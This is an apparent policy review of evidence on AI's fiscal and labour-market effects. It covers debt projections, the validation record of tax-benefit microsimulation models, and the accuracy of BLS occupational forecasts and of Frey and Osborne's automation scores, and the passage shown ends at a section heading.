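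The Trump administration, which assumes growth of 3% a year, projects that the deficit will halve over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). CBO's rules of thumb suggest that growth could supply only part of that reduction. If faster productivity growth accounted for the whole 1.2-point difference from CBO's 1.8% growth forecast, multiplying CBO's estimate for a 0.1-point change by twelve would give savings of $2.0 trillion to $4.5 trillion, or between 8% and 19% of the projected deficits. This stretches a rule meant for small changes, but it leaves a wide gap, which the administration fills partly with tariff revenue and lower interest rates. Lawder and Cowan report that the administration cites AI productivity as a reason for lower rates, whereas CBO expects faster productivity growth to raise them. If CBO is right,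 the effect of AI productivity on interest rates would add to the deficit rather than reduce it.

On this evidence, AI growth would very probably slow the rise in US debt. Stopping the rise would require a boom several times larger than CBO expects, and Congress would have to avoid spending the extra revenue or cutting taxes. However, CBO's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (December 2024) described it as uncertain whether AI would raise or lower federal revenue and spending.

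### Which links can data test?

Analysts can use past productivity booms to test how well a model projects the effect of productivity growth on tax revenue. US productivity, for example, grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2007. An analyst could take a budget model from before the boom, replace its productivity assumption with actual growth, keep the tax law of the time, and compare the projected revenue with what the Treasury collected. The comparison has to exclude the effects of later changes in the law, such as the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. The analyst also has to judge whether to count the large capital gains tax receipts from the stock-market boom of the late 1990s as part of the response to productivity. The same question will come up with AI shares. This test is narrower than scoring official budget forecasts, whose errors also reflect recessions and new laws.

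Tax records could test the 15% rate on capital income, including its most arbitrary step, the allowance for evasion. Benefit records from earlier waves of layoffs could show how many displaced workers claim support, and for how long. Dynan and colleagues leave this out, but they cite research finding that telephone operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switching tended, a decade later, to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. The response of interest rates is harder to test, because there have been few productivity booms and many other factors move rates.

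No data can validate an assumption about what a future Congress or Parliament will choose. Records of past spending can show whether an assumption departs from past practice. They also provide a naive benchmark, in which spending keeps its present share of GDP. The OBR includes this as an alternative scenario.

Forecasters have to choose what "unchanged policy" means. The OBR's baseline assumes that income tax thresholds rise with earnings, although the legal default is for them to rise with prices. Raising them with prices for fifty years would increase annual receipts by 6% of GDP and leave debt at about 150% of GDP in 2075–76, before allowing for people working less because of higher taxes. In the OBR's projections, this improves the public finances more than an extra 0.3 percentage points of TFP growth every year.

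## What has the validation of microsimulation models found?

Microsimulation models calculate taxes and benefits household by household, so they can show which households lose income when jobs disappear and how much of the loss the benefit system replaces. Debt projections like those of Dynan and colleagues can't show this because they work with national totals. Governments have used microsimulation models since the late 1960s, and researchers have occasionally checked their results against what happened.

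### How a tax-benefit model runs

A tax-benefit model starts with a survey of real households, each with a weight equal to the number of households it represents in the population. *UKMOD Country Report 2023-2030* (van de Ven and Popova, 2026) documents UKMOD, a British model that uses the government's Family Resources Survey.

Surveys are always out of date, so analysts update the data, a step called ageing. In static ageing, they raise each household's income in line with earnings and prices, and may also adjust the survey weights so that the sample matches newer population or unemployment figures. Dynamic models, mostly used for pensions, instead simulate each person's working life year by year.

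The program then applies the tax and benefit rules to every household, in a fixed order because one benefit can count as income for another. Some people who qualify for a benefit never claim it, so the model needs a take-up rate. UKMOD uses an assumed probability of claiming. The standard assumption in EUROMOD, the European Union's model, is that everyone claims. Finally, the program multiplies each household's result by its weight and adds up the weighted results.

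Suppose a worker earned $40,000 in the survey year and the household's weight is 1,500. Two years of 3% pay growth bring the salary to $42,436. If the tax rate is 20% on income above $12,000, the worker pays $6,087. To simulate displacement, the analyst sets the salary to zero and reruns the rules. The government loses the $6,087, and if the household claims an unemployment payment of $15,000, the total cost is $21,087, or $31.6 million when multiplied by the weight. If the household doesn't claim, the weighted cost is $9.1 million, so the take-up assumption alone changes the estimate more than threefold.

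### Feeding AI into the model

Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute and Department of Finance published a calculation of this kind in April 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) used SWITCH, the institute's tax-benefit model, with a 2022 household survey adjusted to represent 2025.

For the size of the shock, they took from Goldman Sachs economists' 2023 research an estimate that AI could replace 7% of US jobs, and a wage rise of 2.6% for people who stay in work. They spread the job losses over 39 occupation groups in proportion to exposure:

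job loss in a group = 7% × group's exposure ÷ average exposure.

The exposure score is a version of the AIOE that gives lower scores to occupations where AI is more likely to assist people than replace them, for example because the work involves responsibility for others' health. General and keyboard clerks lose 18% of their jobs, computing professionals 13.7%, and health professionals none.

Within each group, the program picks the workers who lose their jobs at random. It assumes that none has found other work and that all have been unemployed for more than nine months, by which time their insurance-based benefits have run out. Doorley and colleagues also raised the return on savings and investments by 0.4 percentage points. They then applied Ireland's 2025 tax and welfare rules to the sample with and without these changes, and averaged the results over 50 random draws.

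Households at every income level lose income on average, and those near the top lose the most. Taxes and benefits absorb almost all of the loss for the poorest fifth of households and about half of it at the top. When Doorley and colleagues tried 50 combinations of job losses up to 10% and wage rises up to 5%, the change in net government revenue ranged from a fall of nearly a quarter to a rise of 14%.

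The study refers readers to a 2023 validation for the accuracy of SWITCH itself. Its other checks are sensitivity analyses. A second exposure index gave very similar results, and spreading the job losses evenly across occupations reduced the losses of high-income households. The study also reports confidence intervals from the 50 draws, but these cover only the program's random selection of workers. None of these checks compares the AI shock with an actual outcome.

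The calculation also depends on where the exposure scale starts. AIOE scores only rank occupations, so they have no natural zero. Doorley and colleagues set zero at the least exposed group, which is why health professionals lose no jobs. Before that adjustment, the group averages ran from 3.73 for health professionals to 5.67 for general clerks. Spreading the 7% in proportion to those averages would make the losses much more even, at about 6% of jobs for health professionals and about 9% for clerks.

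The capital shock is even cruder. It raises the assumed return from 1.005% to 1.405%, which gives every saver 40% more income from their savings, whether the money is in a deposit account or in technology shares. Doorley and colleagues acknowledge that the survey also misses much of the income of the richest 1%. ESRI's announcement of the study, *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality*, adds that the study could not account for new jobs that AI might create.

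In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026) simulated US federal revenue if AI displaced 10% of workers. They varied whether those workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. They conclude that higher corporate tax receipts would not make up for the lost taxes on pay unless Congress raised corporate tax rates significantly. The summary from RAND, their research institute, gives no error range and no comparison with past revenue.

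### Thirteen studies in more than twenty years

The most thorough review of whether microsimulation models can be trusted is still a 1991 report by a National Research Council panel. Two US government departments requested it because such models were shaping legislation. In 1988, for example, the TRIM2 model's estimate of the cost of a national minimum welfare benefit helped defeat the proposal.

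By then, agencies and their contractors had built at least six major models and 10 to 20 minor ones. The panel searched for every validation study and found 13. Nine compared a model's results with outside data, and only one had clearly done so for more than one period. Five models had gone through a formal sensitivity analysis. The panel considered much of this work very good, but there was too little of it to say how accurate any model usually was.

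The National Research Council panel blamed the lack of validation partly on working conditions. Analysts had to estimate the cost of many variants of a proposal under time pressure, and legislators wanted exact figures that added up, which gave analysts little reason to publish an error range.

### The TRIM2 experiment

The panel then ran its own test of TRIM2 with the Urban Institute, using Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), at the time the main US cash welfare programme for poor families. The researchers applied the 1987 rules to survey data for 1983 and compared the results with a sample of 1987 case records.

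They varied three components of the model, choosing alternatives that had seemed about equally reasonable beforehand:

- **Missing households.** The survey misses some groups of people. TRIM2 ignored this, and the alternative gave extra weight to the kinds of household that surveys tend to miss.
- **Monthly earnings.** AFDC assessed families month by month, but the survey recorded annual earnings. The researchers tried TRIM2's current method of dividing up the year and an older, simpler one.
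- **Ageing.** They tried no ageing, ageing the population, ageing the population and unemployment, and ageing both of these and incomes.

Three choices, with two, two and four options, give 16 versions of the model. To age the data, the researchers used the actual 1987 figures for population, unemployment and income growth, which were not available in 1983. Any remaining error therefore came from the model and its data, not from a bad economic forecast.

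| Change from 1983 to 1987 | Actual | Lowest of 16 versions | Highest of 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | +98,000 | −213,000 | +293,000 |
| Total benefits | +$2.5 billion | +$1.6 billion | +$3.7 billion |
| Share with no adult earnings (percentage points) | −2.3 | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| Share with a black head of family (percentage points) | −2.8 | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| Share with youngest child under 5 (percentage points) | −0.1 | −2.8 | −0.6 |

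Some versions predicted a rise in the number of participants and others a fall. For the last three rows, the actual change lay outside the range of all 16 versions' predictions, so even an analyst who reported the full range would have missed it.

The errors are smaller relative to the size of the programme. The increase of 98,000 was 2.7% of the 1983 caseload, so that caseload was about 3.6 million. If the model's 1983 figure matched the records, the lowest version put the 1987 caseload about 8% too low and the highest about 5% too high. Errors of that size in a total can easily be bigger than the change legislators want to know about. Subtracting the 1983 estimate from the 1987 one didn't cancel them, because ageing affected only the 1987 estimate.

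The panel also compared the model with a naive benchmark, the 1983 records with no change. The benchmark was off by 98,000 participants, so a version could beat it only if its estimated change was between zero and 196,000, and many versions fell outside that range. On total benefits, every version beat the benchmark, which was off by the full $2.5 billion, while the worst version was off by $1.2 billion. The versions were also far more accurate than the old records on the size of families' benefits, but the old records were more accurate on families' gross income than any of the 16 versions.

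No version of the model was best on every measure. The panel measured how far each version's description of the caseload differed from the 1987 records, using a statistic that is zero for a perfect match. For a two-way split such as male or female, chance would not normally produce a score above 6.6. In the standard model, full ageing improved the score for the sex of the family head from 28 to 0, but worsened the score for whether the head had a spouse from 1 to 20.

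The experiment also exposed an unexpected problem. The 1987 rules sometimes gave better results with 1983 data than with 1987 data. When the researchers investigated, they found that the later survey had too few eligible families in eight states. The simulated number of eligible families had dropped by 29% in Connecticut and 32% in New Mexico in a single year. Sampling variation explained some of these drops, but Michigan's 22% drop remained unexplained.

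The panel called its experiment purely illustrative because it covered one model, one four-year period and one fairly small change in the law. Unemployment also fell from 8% to 5% over those years, which affected some groups much more than others. The work took about 1,400 hours and cost at least $60,000. The ageing options were the most expensive part because the model's designers had not planned for anyone to swap them. The panel recommended that agencies spend perhaps 10 to 15% of their modelling budgets on validation and pay separate organisations for the most thorough checks.

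### Four other cases

The earlier studies that the National Research Council panel reviewed help to explain where such errors come from.

Robert Haveman and Jeffrey Lacker compared two dynamic pension models, DYNASIM and PRISM, in 1984. For the average private pension of a 65-year-old man in the year 2000, DYNASIM projected $3,509 and PRISM projected $6,160, 76% more. The models used different samples, equations and assumptions about the future. They found that part of the gap arose because the models linked fixed dollar amounts in pension rules to different indices. That difference alone made PRISM's estimate of payments from one type of pension plan nearly 50% higher. Haveman and Lacker described both models as effectively "black boxes" and, without the budget to swap components between them, could not say which projection was more reliable.

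Pat Doyle and Carole Trippe tested MATH, a model of the food stamp programme, in 1989. Using a survey from around the right year, the model came close to the actual cost and caseload in August 1984. But it simulated too few households with school-age children who received public assistance, and too many with elderly members and earnings. Switching to a different survey didn't fix either problem.

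Doyle and Trippe took 1980 data, aged them to 1984, and compared the result with the real 1984 survey. Ageing improved the match for the characteristics it adjusted directly. For others, such as household income relative to the poverty line, it made no difference or made the match slightly worse. Reweighting a sample to match the population's age distribution doesn't ensure that it contains the right number of poor people.

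Roger Kormendi and Philip Meguire carried out the one study that clearly tested more than one period. In 1988, they used TRIM2 to simulate changes in welfare from 1979 to 1985, when Congress made large cuts, and from 1983 to 1985, when it passed no major welfare law. For the longer period, the model's errors were generally 5 to 30% for the number of recipients but only 1 to 6% for the benefits paid. This was surprising, because the modellers routinely adjusted TRIM2 to match official counts of recipients, not official spending. Kormendi and Meguire also ran the old rules on new data and the new rules on old data, to separate the law's effect from the economy's.

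Experts and models once agreed on a mistaken take-up rate for AFDC because both relied on the same faulty survey. For years, analysts believed that more than 90% of eligible families claimed the benefit, and their models agreed. After 1980, the simulated rate fell to about 80% because the Census Bureau had changed how its survey coded family relationships, not because families had changed their behaviour. The new coding revealed about a million eligible families living in other people's households, and these families were less likely to claim.

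Comparing models' results can still reveal a mistake in one of them. When Congress considered making every state offer AFDC to two-parent families with an unemployed parent, TRIM2 projected that more single-parent families would also claim benefits, but CBO's model did not. Analysts found that TRIM2 used the two-parent programme as an indicator of a state's generosity, so it raised take-up for everyone once the programme became compulsory.

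### The models now in use

Some models' documentation now routinely includes checks against outside data. UKMOD's 2026 country report has a validation chapter covering caseloads and spending for individual taxes and benefits, inequality, and poverty. The chapter ends with a summary of "health warnings", much like the quality profiles that the 1991 panel wanted agencies to publish. The Joint Research Centre (2022), the European Commission's research service, also compared EUROMOD's estimates with external statistics in its report on tax-benefit systems from 2018 to 2021.

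The Joint Research Centre's *Main reasons for discrepancies between EU-SILC and EUROMOD indicators* explains why EUROMOD's results can differ from official figures based on EU-SILC, the EU's household income survey. The survey uses the taxes and benefits that people report or that appear in official records, whereas EUROMOD calculates what people should pay and receive under the rules. Because EUROMOD's standard settings assume that everyone claims their benefits and nobody evades tax, simulated incomes can be more equal, and poverty lower, than in the survey. In an AI scenario, a model with these settings would tend to overstate how far benefits replace a displaced worker's lost income.

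Annual comparisons of this kind test whether a model reproduces the existing system, which is easier than predicting a change four years ahead, as in the 1991 test. A model can pass an annual comparison because its developers have adjusted it to match the official totals, as TRIM2's developers had done for recipients. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses EUROMOD in a more demanding way, simulating government transfers for its early estimates of household income. Analysts can compare those estimates with the full survey once it is ready.

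### What carries over to AI

The TRIM2 researchers could check their results because there were records of every AFDC payment. No government keeps a record of workers who lost their jobs to AI. If unemployment rises, the cause could be AI, a recession or something else, so researchers can't check an AI scenario against a similar count. They could also test TRIM2 repeatedly because AFDC ran for decades, but AI will spread only once.

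For industrial robots, an earlier technology, researchers could measure the shock to wages and employment instead of assuming it. In *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe*, Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues (2023) estimated how robots affected wages and employment in 14 European countries between 2006 and 2018, then fed the estimates into EUROMOD. They found that robots reduced the relative pay and employment of the most exposed groups but had little effect on household income inequality, largely because households had other earners and governments provided support. This result doesn't transfer directly to AI, because exposure to AI is highest in better-paid jobs. Researchers can apply the same method to AI only once there are enough years of data to separate its effect from other influences.

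The 1991 experiment probably understates the uncertainty in an AI scenario. Its 16 versions disagreed about the direction of change even though none relied on an economic forecast, since those that aged the data used actual 1987 figures. In an AI scenario, even the number of jobs lost is a guess. In the Irish study, the change in net revenue differs by almost 40 percentage points between the best and worst cases, depending on the guesses about job losses and wages. Improving how SWITCH models benefit rules would hardly narrow that range, though it would make the estimate for any given number of job losses more reliable.

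Doyle and Trippe's finding about ageing applies here because adding displacement to a survey is similar to ageing it. The Irish analysts controlled how many people lose their jobs in each occupation group, but not their ages, savings or family circumstances. A 24-year-old clerk who lives with working parents may qualify for much less state support than a clerk in the same group who is a single parent of three. If employers mostly stop hiring young people, choosing at random which workers are displaced would give the wrong mix. Doorley and colleagues recognise that younger workers might be more likely to lose their jobs, and rely on the concentration of young workers in certain occupations to capture some of the difference.

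Estimates of benefit take-up are also likely to be wrong, in a direction that is hard to predict. In the Irish scenario, about 5% of people in each of the two richest tenths of households become unemployed, compared with less than 1% in each of the two poorest. Evidence on who claims means-tested benefits comes mostly from poorer families. Former managers and programmers might not bother to claim a small payment, or might claim more readily because they find the forms easier.

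Analysts can test the second half of the calculation, from job loss to taxes and benefits, without waiting for AI to displace workers. Bornukova and Riera Mallol (2026) used EUROMOD to simulate how the tax and benefit systems of all 27 EU countries would respond to hypothetical unemployment shocks. An analyst could simulate a real shock the same way by entering the jobs lost in the 2008 financial crisis by occupation, applying the rules of the time, and comparing the simulated benefit claims and tax receipts with official records. Van de Ven and Popova document data on British furloughs during the pandemic by month, industry and pay, but a test based on that period would be harder to interpret because the government was supporting wages under emergency rules that may not return when AI displaces workers.

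## How well have past forecasts of occupational change done?

To simulate AI in a tax-benefit model, an analyst has to specify which occupations will shrink and by how much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has projected changes in US occupations for decades and later compares its projections with what happened. Economists have also checked past estimates of automation and offshoring that implied much larger changes.

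### How BLS makes its projections

*How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) describes how BLS projects employment. BLS first projects population, GDP and the share of people in the labour force for the whole economy. It then projects what consumers will buy from each industry, along with exports and imports, and works out how many workers each industry will need to produce that much. Finally, it uses a table called the National Employment Matrix to divide each industry's jobs among occupations.

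In 2019, for example, ticket agents made up 13.9% of workers in scheduled air transport. If BLS expected the industry to employ 500,000 people in ten years and kept that share the same, it would project 69,500 ticket agents there. If its analysts thought online booking would cut the share to 12%, they would project 60,000. BLS then adds up each occupation's jobs across all industries.

New technology affects the projections mainly through these shares, and BLS publishes a reason for each change. For example, it lowers the share of sales managers at car dealerships because more people are buying cars online, and raises the share of IT managers in every industry because organisations rely more on computing. For AI, analysts use exposure estimates to decide which occupations to study first, then look at research and interview experts. They generally change a projection only where they find "convincing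 evidence". BLS made most of its AI-related changes in computing, media and the arts, business and office work, and legal services.

BLS deliberately makes cautious projections. In the notes to its August 2026 projections, it argues that past technologies changed occupations gradually because employers and workers needed time to fit them into their work. It also says that it has no data on how AI's effect on productivity will differ between industries, and that any adjustment for this would be "highly speculative".

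BLS assumes full employment in the final year, so its projections can't show AI causing mass unemployment. If AI raised productivity in every industry by 15%, the figure Goldman Sachs uses, BLS would project higher output and the same number of jobs. The projected total is therefore not evidence that AI won't destroy jobs. BLS says that if technology advanced much faster than in the past, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

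### The official scorecard

BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports that the agency correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or decline 86% of the time. This is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right 82% of the time, because most occupations grow when the economy does and 18 of the 22 major groups grew. BLS expected two groups to shrink and four did, so it missed at least two of the declines.

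Occupations grew by 12.9% on average, twice the 6.5% that BLS had projected. BLS attributes the difference partly to the recoveries from the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* shows that the agency also projected too few wage and salary jobs outside agriculture in 2024, 149.1 million compared with an actual 158.6 million, an error of 6%. BLS's naive benchmark for industries was 13% too low. The agency's projections for some industries were much less accurate. For example, it projected 4.8 million jobs in transport and warehousing, and there were 6.7 million.

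BLS compares shares of employment to judge its occupational projections separately from its projection of total employment. Suppose an economy has three occupations, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the jobs. Ten years later the shares are 46%, 32% and 22%, and BLS had projected 48%, 33% and 19%. BLS's errors are 2, 1 and 3 percentage points, which add up to 6. The naive benchmark assumes that every occupation keeps its original share, so its errors are 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8, or 2 points more than BLS's.

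The table shows the scores for 2014–24 and those from BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012–22. Lower share errors are better.

| Measure | 2012–22 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction right | 77% | 86% |
| Average growth, projected | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Average growth, actual | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| Share error, major groups: BLS | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Share error, major groups: naive benchmark | 10.1 | 11.5 |
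| Share error, detailed occupations: BLS | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| Share error, detailed occupations: naive benchmark | 17.8 | 21.1 |
| Detailed occupations where BLS was closer | 432 | 475 |
| Detailed occupations where the benchmark was closer | 316 | 345 |

BLS's total error for detailed occupations was 7% smaller than the benchmark's in 2014–24 and 4% smaller in 2012–22. The two periods overlap by eight years and both include the pandemic, so they aren't independent tests.

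The margin is small partly because the benchmark is hard to beat. Each misplaced job counts twice in the error, once in the occupation projected too high and once in the one projected too low, so an error of 21.1 means the benchmark put about 10.6% of jobs in the wrong occupation. BLS put 9.8% in the wrong one, an improvement of less than one job in a hundred.

BLS also tends to underestimate large shifts. Office and administrative work has been losing share since at least 2000. Its share fell by 2.07 percentage points in 2014–24 and BLS was off by 1.44, so the agency seems to have anticipated only about 0.6 points, less than a third of the change. The figures for 2012–22 imply the same proportion. BLS did much better on production jobs, with an error of 0.29 against the benchmark's 0.84, and worse on healthcare support, where the share hardly changed but BLS was off by 0.46. Many exposure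 scores are highest for office work, so underestimating change there is a particular problem.

In an older test, BLS compared its 1988–2000 projections for 338 occupations with the outcomes, using growth categories that ran from declining to growing much faster than average. It had put 87 occupations in the right category and another 100 one category away. For 12 occupations, BLS had projected very fast growth and employment declined, or the reverse.

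Atalay found that BLS projections explained 16.3% of the variation in occupations' growth for 2000–2010 and 25.6% for 2010–2019. By this measure, the projections had real skill but left most of the variation unexplained.

### Past trends as a benchmark

The rule that every occupation keeps its share ignores whether the occupation was already growing or shrinking. A stricter benchmark extends each occupation's past trend. Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, used this benchmark in a 2025 working paper to test the forecasts in the Occupational Outlook Handbook, BLS's careers guide. According to Anthropic's report on observed exposure, which he co-wrote, the forecasts were right about direction but added little to a straight-line extension of past trends.

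*Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Indicator from Planet Money on which Massenkoff appeared, reports that the handbook was right roughly 70% of the time about whether an occupation would grow or shrink. It also reports that the third of occupations with the best projections grew by 57% over two decades, compared with 12% for the third with the worst.

Growing occupations tend to keep growing, so a forecaster who follows trends will rank occupations fairly well. That ranking is enough for a student choosing a career, but it is much less useful for studying AI's effects, where the question is which occupations are about to depart from their trends.

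Another BLS study allows a rough comparison. Michael Handel's 2022 article *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* covers 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk. It reports how each occupation changed from 1999 to 2009, how BLS projected it would change from 2008 to 2018, and how it actually changed.

| Occupation | Change, 1999–2009 | BLS projection, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
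|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Journalists and news analysts | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Personal financial advisers | +86.9% | +30.1% | +30.4% |
| Loan officers | +49.0% | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +22.2% | +49.4% |

In the first four rows, extending the previous decade's trend would have been more accurate than the BLS projection. BLS expected steep declines to ease off or reverse, but they continued. In the last three rows BLS was closer, because it expected booms to fade and they did. Across the 26 occupations with complete figures, the earlier trend was closer for 13 and BLS for the other 13. This result agrees with Massenkoff's finding, but it is only a rough check, because the occupations aren't a random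 sample and the 1999–2009 figures leave out self-employed people.

The worst misses also had little to do with automation. BLS analysts attributed the decline in telemarketing mostly to "do not call" registers and caller ID, and the decline in programming jobs mostly to offshoring. Even a perfect measure of what machines could do in 2008 would not have predicted either decline.

### Did Frey and Osborne's scores predict anything?

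Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate is old enough to test. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, compared the probability of automation that Frey and Osborne gave each occupation with its change in employment from 2013 to 2018. Because Frey and Osborne had not tried to forecast employment, which depends on much besides technology, Coelli and Borland tested only whether the probabilities were related to employment growth across occupations.

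The automation-risk scores were only weakly related to employment growth. Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% in five years, compared with 10.9% in the rest. A gap that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if the scores were irrelevant. The relationship was clearer using the full probabilities instead of a single cutoff. Occupations scored as certain to be automatable grew 6.6 percentage points less than those scored as having no risk. But the scores accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations.

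Coelli and Borland then added an older classification, used by economists since 2003, that sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly cognitive or manual. Routine cognitive jobs, such as office and sales work, grew by about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11 to 12%. After they controlled for these groups, the gap linked to Frey and Osborne's machine-learning scores shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero, so the scores had no detectable predictive value beyond the four categories.

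Coelli and Borland blame the scores' poor performance on the labels that experts assigned by hand. The experts had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, for example, although the job includes interviewing staff and advising managers. The scores were also higher for occupations that demand dexterity, which Frey and Osborne considered an obstacle to automation. Their theory about dexterity held up somewhat better than the labels, because jobs that required the least dexterity grew more slowly than jobs that required a moderate amount. The scores also put personal care aides at high risk, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in five years.

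Atalay's comparison for 2010–2019 is more favorable to Frey and Osborne's scores. They accounted for 18.5% of the variation in occupational growth, not far behind the BLS projections. Together, the scores and projections accounted for more than a third of the variation, 8.3 percentage points more than the BLS projections alone.

The studies probably disagree because Coelli and Borland used 701 detailed occupations, while Atalay's charts show broader groups such as "therapists, nurses, veterinarians". Grouping averages out chance events in small occupations and leaves the broad pattern, which any reasonable score will predict more easily. The different periods don't explain the disagreement, since the scores accounted for just 1% of the variation when Coelli and Borland tried 2010–2018.

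The two conclusions are also compatible. Atalay found that Frey and Osborne's scores correlate at 0.79 with how routine an occupation is. BLS had underestimated the decline of office work, so a score that largely measures routineness could improve on its projections. The same score would add nothing to Coelli and Borland's analysis, which already accounted for routineness.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the most recent test. It compares Frey and Osborne's risk ratings with employment changes in 70 occupations. From 2019 to 2024, average employment fell by 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones.

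These averages count every occupation equally, so small occupations can distort them. The high-risk group includes fashion and other models, whose number rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average is also a 6% fall. A 55% rise among prosthodontists, a small dental specialty, helps raise the low-risk average. Half of the 16 low-risk occupations grew and half shrank, and the typical one barely changed.

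The choice of occupations limits the result further. Broady and colleagues took them from Microsoft's lists of the 40 occupations where Copilot is most applicable and the 40 where it is least, which leave out every occupation in between. Employment grew by 4% in the occupations on the first list and fell by about 1% in those on the second. But the pandemic hit in-person work hardest, and generative AI was widely available for only the last two of the five years, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of Copilot or its competitors.

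### The jobs that writers singled out

Handel's 27 occupations are examples that writers chose to illustrate their warnings, so they test a looser kind of forecast. Employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% from 2008 to 2018, while total employment grew by 6.6%. BLS had projected 7.8% for the group, which was close because large errors cancelled out. It had underestimated growth by about 510,000 jobs among fast-food workers and about 655,000 among warehouse and freight labourers, and overestimated growth by about 350,000 among retail salespeople.

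Ten of the occupations, including truck drivers, cleaners and fast-food workers, had felt little effect from earlier computing, so a decline there would have pointed to robots or AI. They grew by 13.9%. The other 17, including cashiers, programmers and ticket agents, had been losing work for years to websites, offshoring and ordinary software. They grew by only 2.7%.

Household robots show how a machine can take over a task without much effect on the job. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, and vacuuming takes up a fair amount of a cleaner's time, but the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3% between 2008 and 2018.

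Radiology is the best-known example among skilled jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was very pessimistic about radiologists' prospects over the next five to ten years. A paper in a leading radiology journal suggested that the specialty might soon cease to exist. Handel found that the number of radiologists treating US patients rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 37,068 in 2019, though their share of all doctors treating patients slipped from 4.4% in 2014 to 4.3%. His data end three years after Hinton's forecast, so they show no early decline in the number of radiologists but don't settle the forecast.

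Handel also measured how often occupations shrink steeply. Losing 47% of jobs over 20 years would mean losing about a quarter in each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank that fast, and they had held 9% of the jobs in 1999. Employment halved within a decade in just 21 occupations, which held 1% of jobs. Handel treats the 47% as a forecast of job losses, which Frey and Osborne said it was not, but his figures are still a useful base rate for such forecasts. They show that steep declines happen regularly, but mostly in small occupations.

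In an earlier scare over offshoring, the economist Alan Blinder estimated in the late 2000s that about a quarter of US jobs could move abroad, because workers could do them without being physically present. A decade later, most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth, according to Anthropic's report, which cites a 2019 follow-up by the economist Adam Ozimek. Atalay also tested the ranking of occupations. He averaged Blinder's index with a similar one by two other economists, and the average accounted for 6.5% of the variation in occupations' growth from 2010 to 2019, about a third as much as Frey and Osborne's scores. Whether a job could move abroad was a poor guide to whether it would, although offshoring did shrink some occupations a great deal, including programming.

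### Do old misses count against new forecasts?

Converting an exposure score directly into a number of lost jobs has a poor record. In the tests above, researchers identified work that a machine or a foreign worker could do, and most of that work continued to employ people. Falling prices, growing demand, adoption costs and redesigned jobs all affect whether a capability leads to job losses, and they will for AI too.

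It is harder to tell what the misses imply about the size of AI's effect. The technology may have worked without reducing employment, or it may not have worked as well as the experts expected. Frey and Osborne's labels classify taxi, bus and delivery drivers as fully automatable, and in 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years, but they were not. Steady employment among drivers in 2018 therefore doesn't show what happens to drivers once such cars are common. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know which employers had adopted the technology, and the tests of Frey and Osborne's scores contain no data on that.

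The 2013 scores also describe a different technology from today's AI. Broady and colleagues argue that machines have since overcome or narrowed the obstacles that Frey and Osborne identified in creative work, social skills and handling objects. The 2013 scores gave writers a 4% probability of automation and public relations specialists 18%, but both are now among the occupations where Copilot is most applicable. How well the old scores predicted occupational change therefore doesn't settle whether scores for today's AI are right.

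Most of these tests also took place before the forecast period had ended. Frey and Osborne's forecast covered a decade or two from 2013, so it ends between 2023 and 2033. Coelli and Borland's test covered five years, between a quarter and a half of that period. The 47% was an estimate of the share of jobs at risk, not of the share that would be lost.

Frey and Osborne made one bolder claim, that computers would probably replace workers in the highest-probability occupations "relatively soon". Broady and colleagues' figures allow a small test of this claim. Ten of their 70 occupations had a probability of 0.95 or more. Eight of those ten shrank between 2019 and 2024, compared with 40 of all 70. Six of the ten shrank by more than 10%, led by telemarketers and switchboard operators. This is modest support for the top of the ranking, but the sample is too small and unusual to be strong evidence,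 and some of these jobs were already disappearing for other reasons.

Sceptics who rely on the BLS record face a similar difficulty, because it shows only how forecasting methods perform when change is gradual. Extending past trends has worked about as well as any other method over the past few decades, but no technology in that period displaced workers across most of the economy at once. If AI causes a sudden break, forecasts based on past trends will be slow to reflect it. BLS's method, which assumes gradual change and full employment, has never been tested under those conditions.

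## How accurate have official growth and budget forecasts been?

Projections of jobs and public debt start from a projection of growth, so errors in the growth projection carry through to them. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the UK Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) regularly compare their old forecasts with what happened. CBO's record goes back to 1976, so it gives a better idea of the typical size of forecast errors than anything yet available for AI.

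### Measuring the errors

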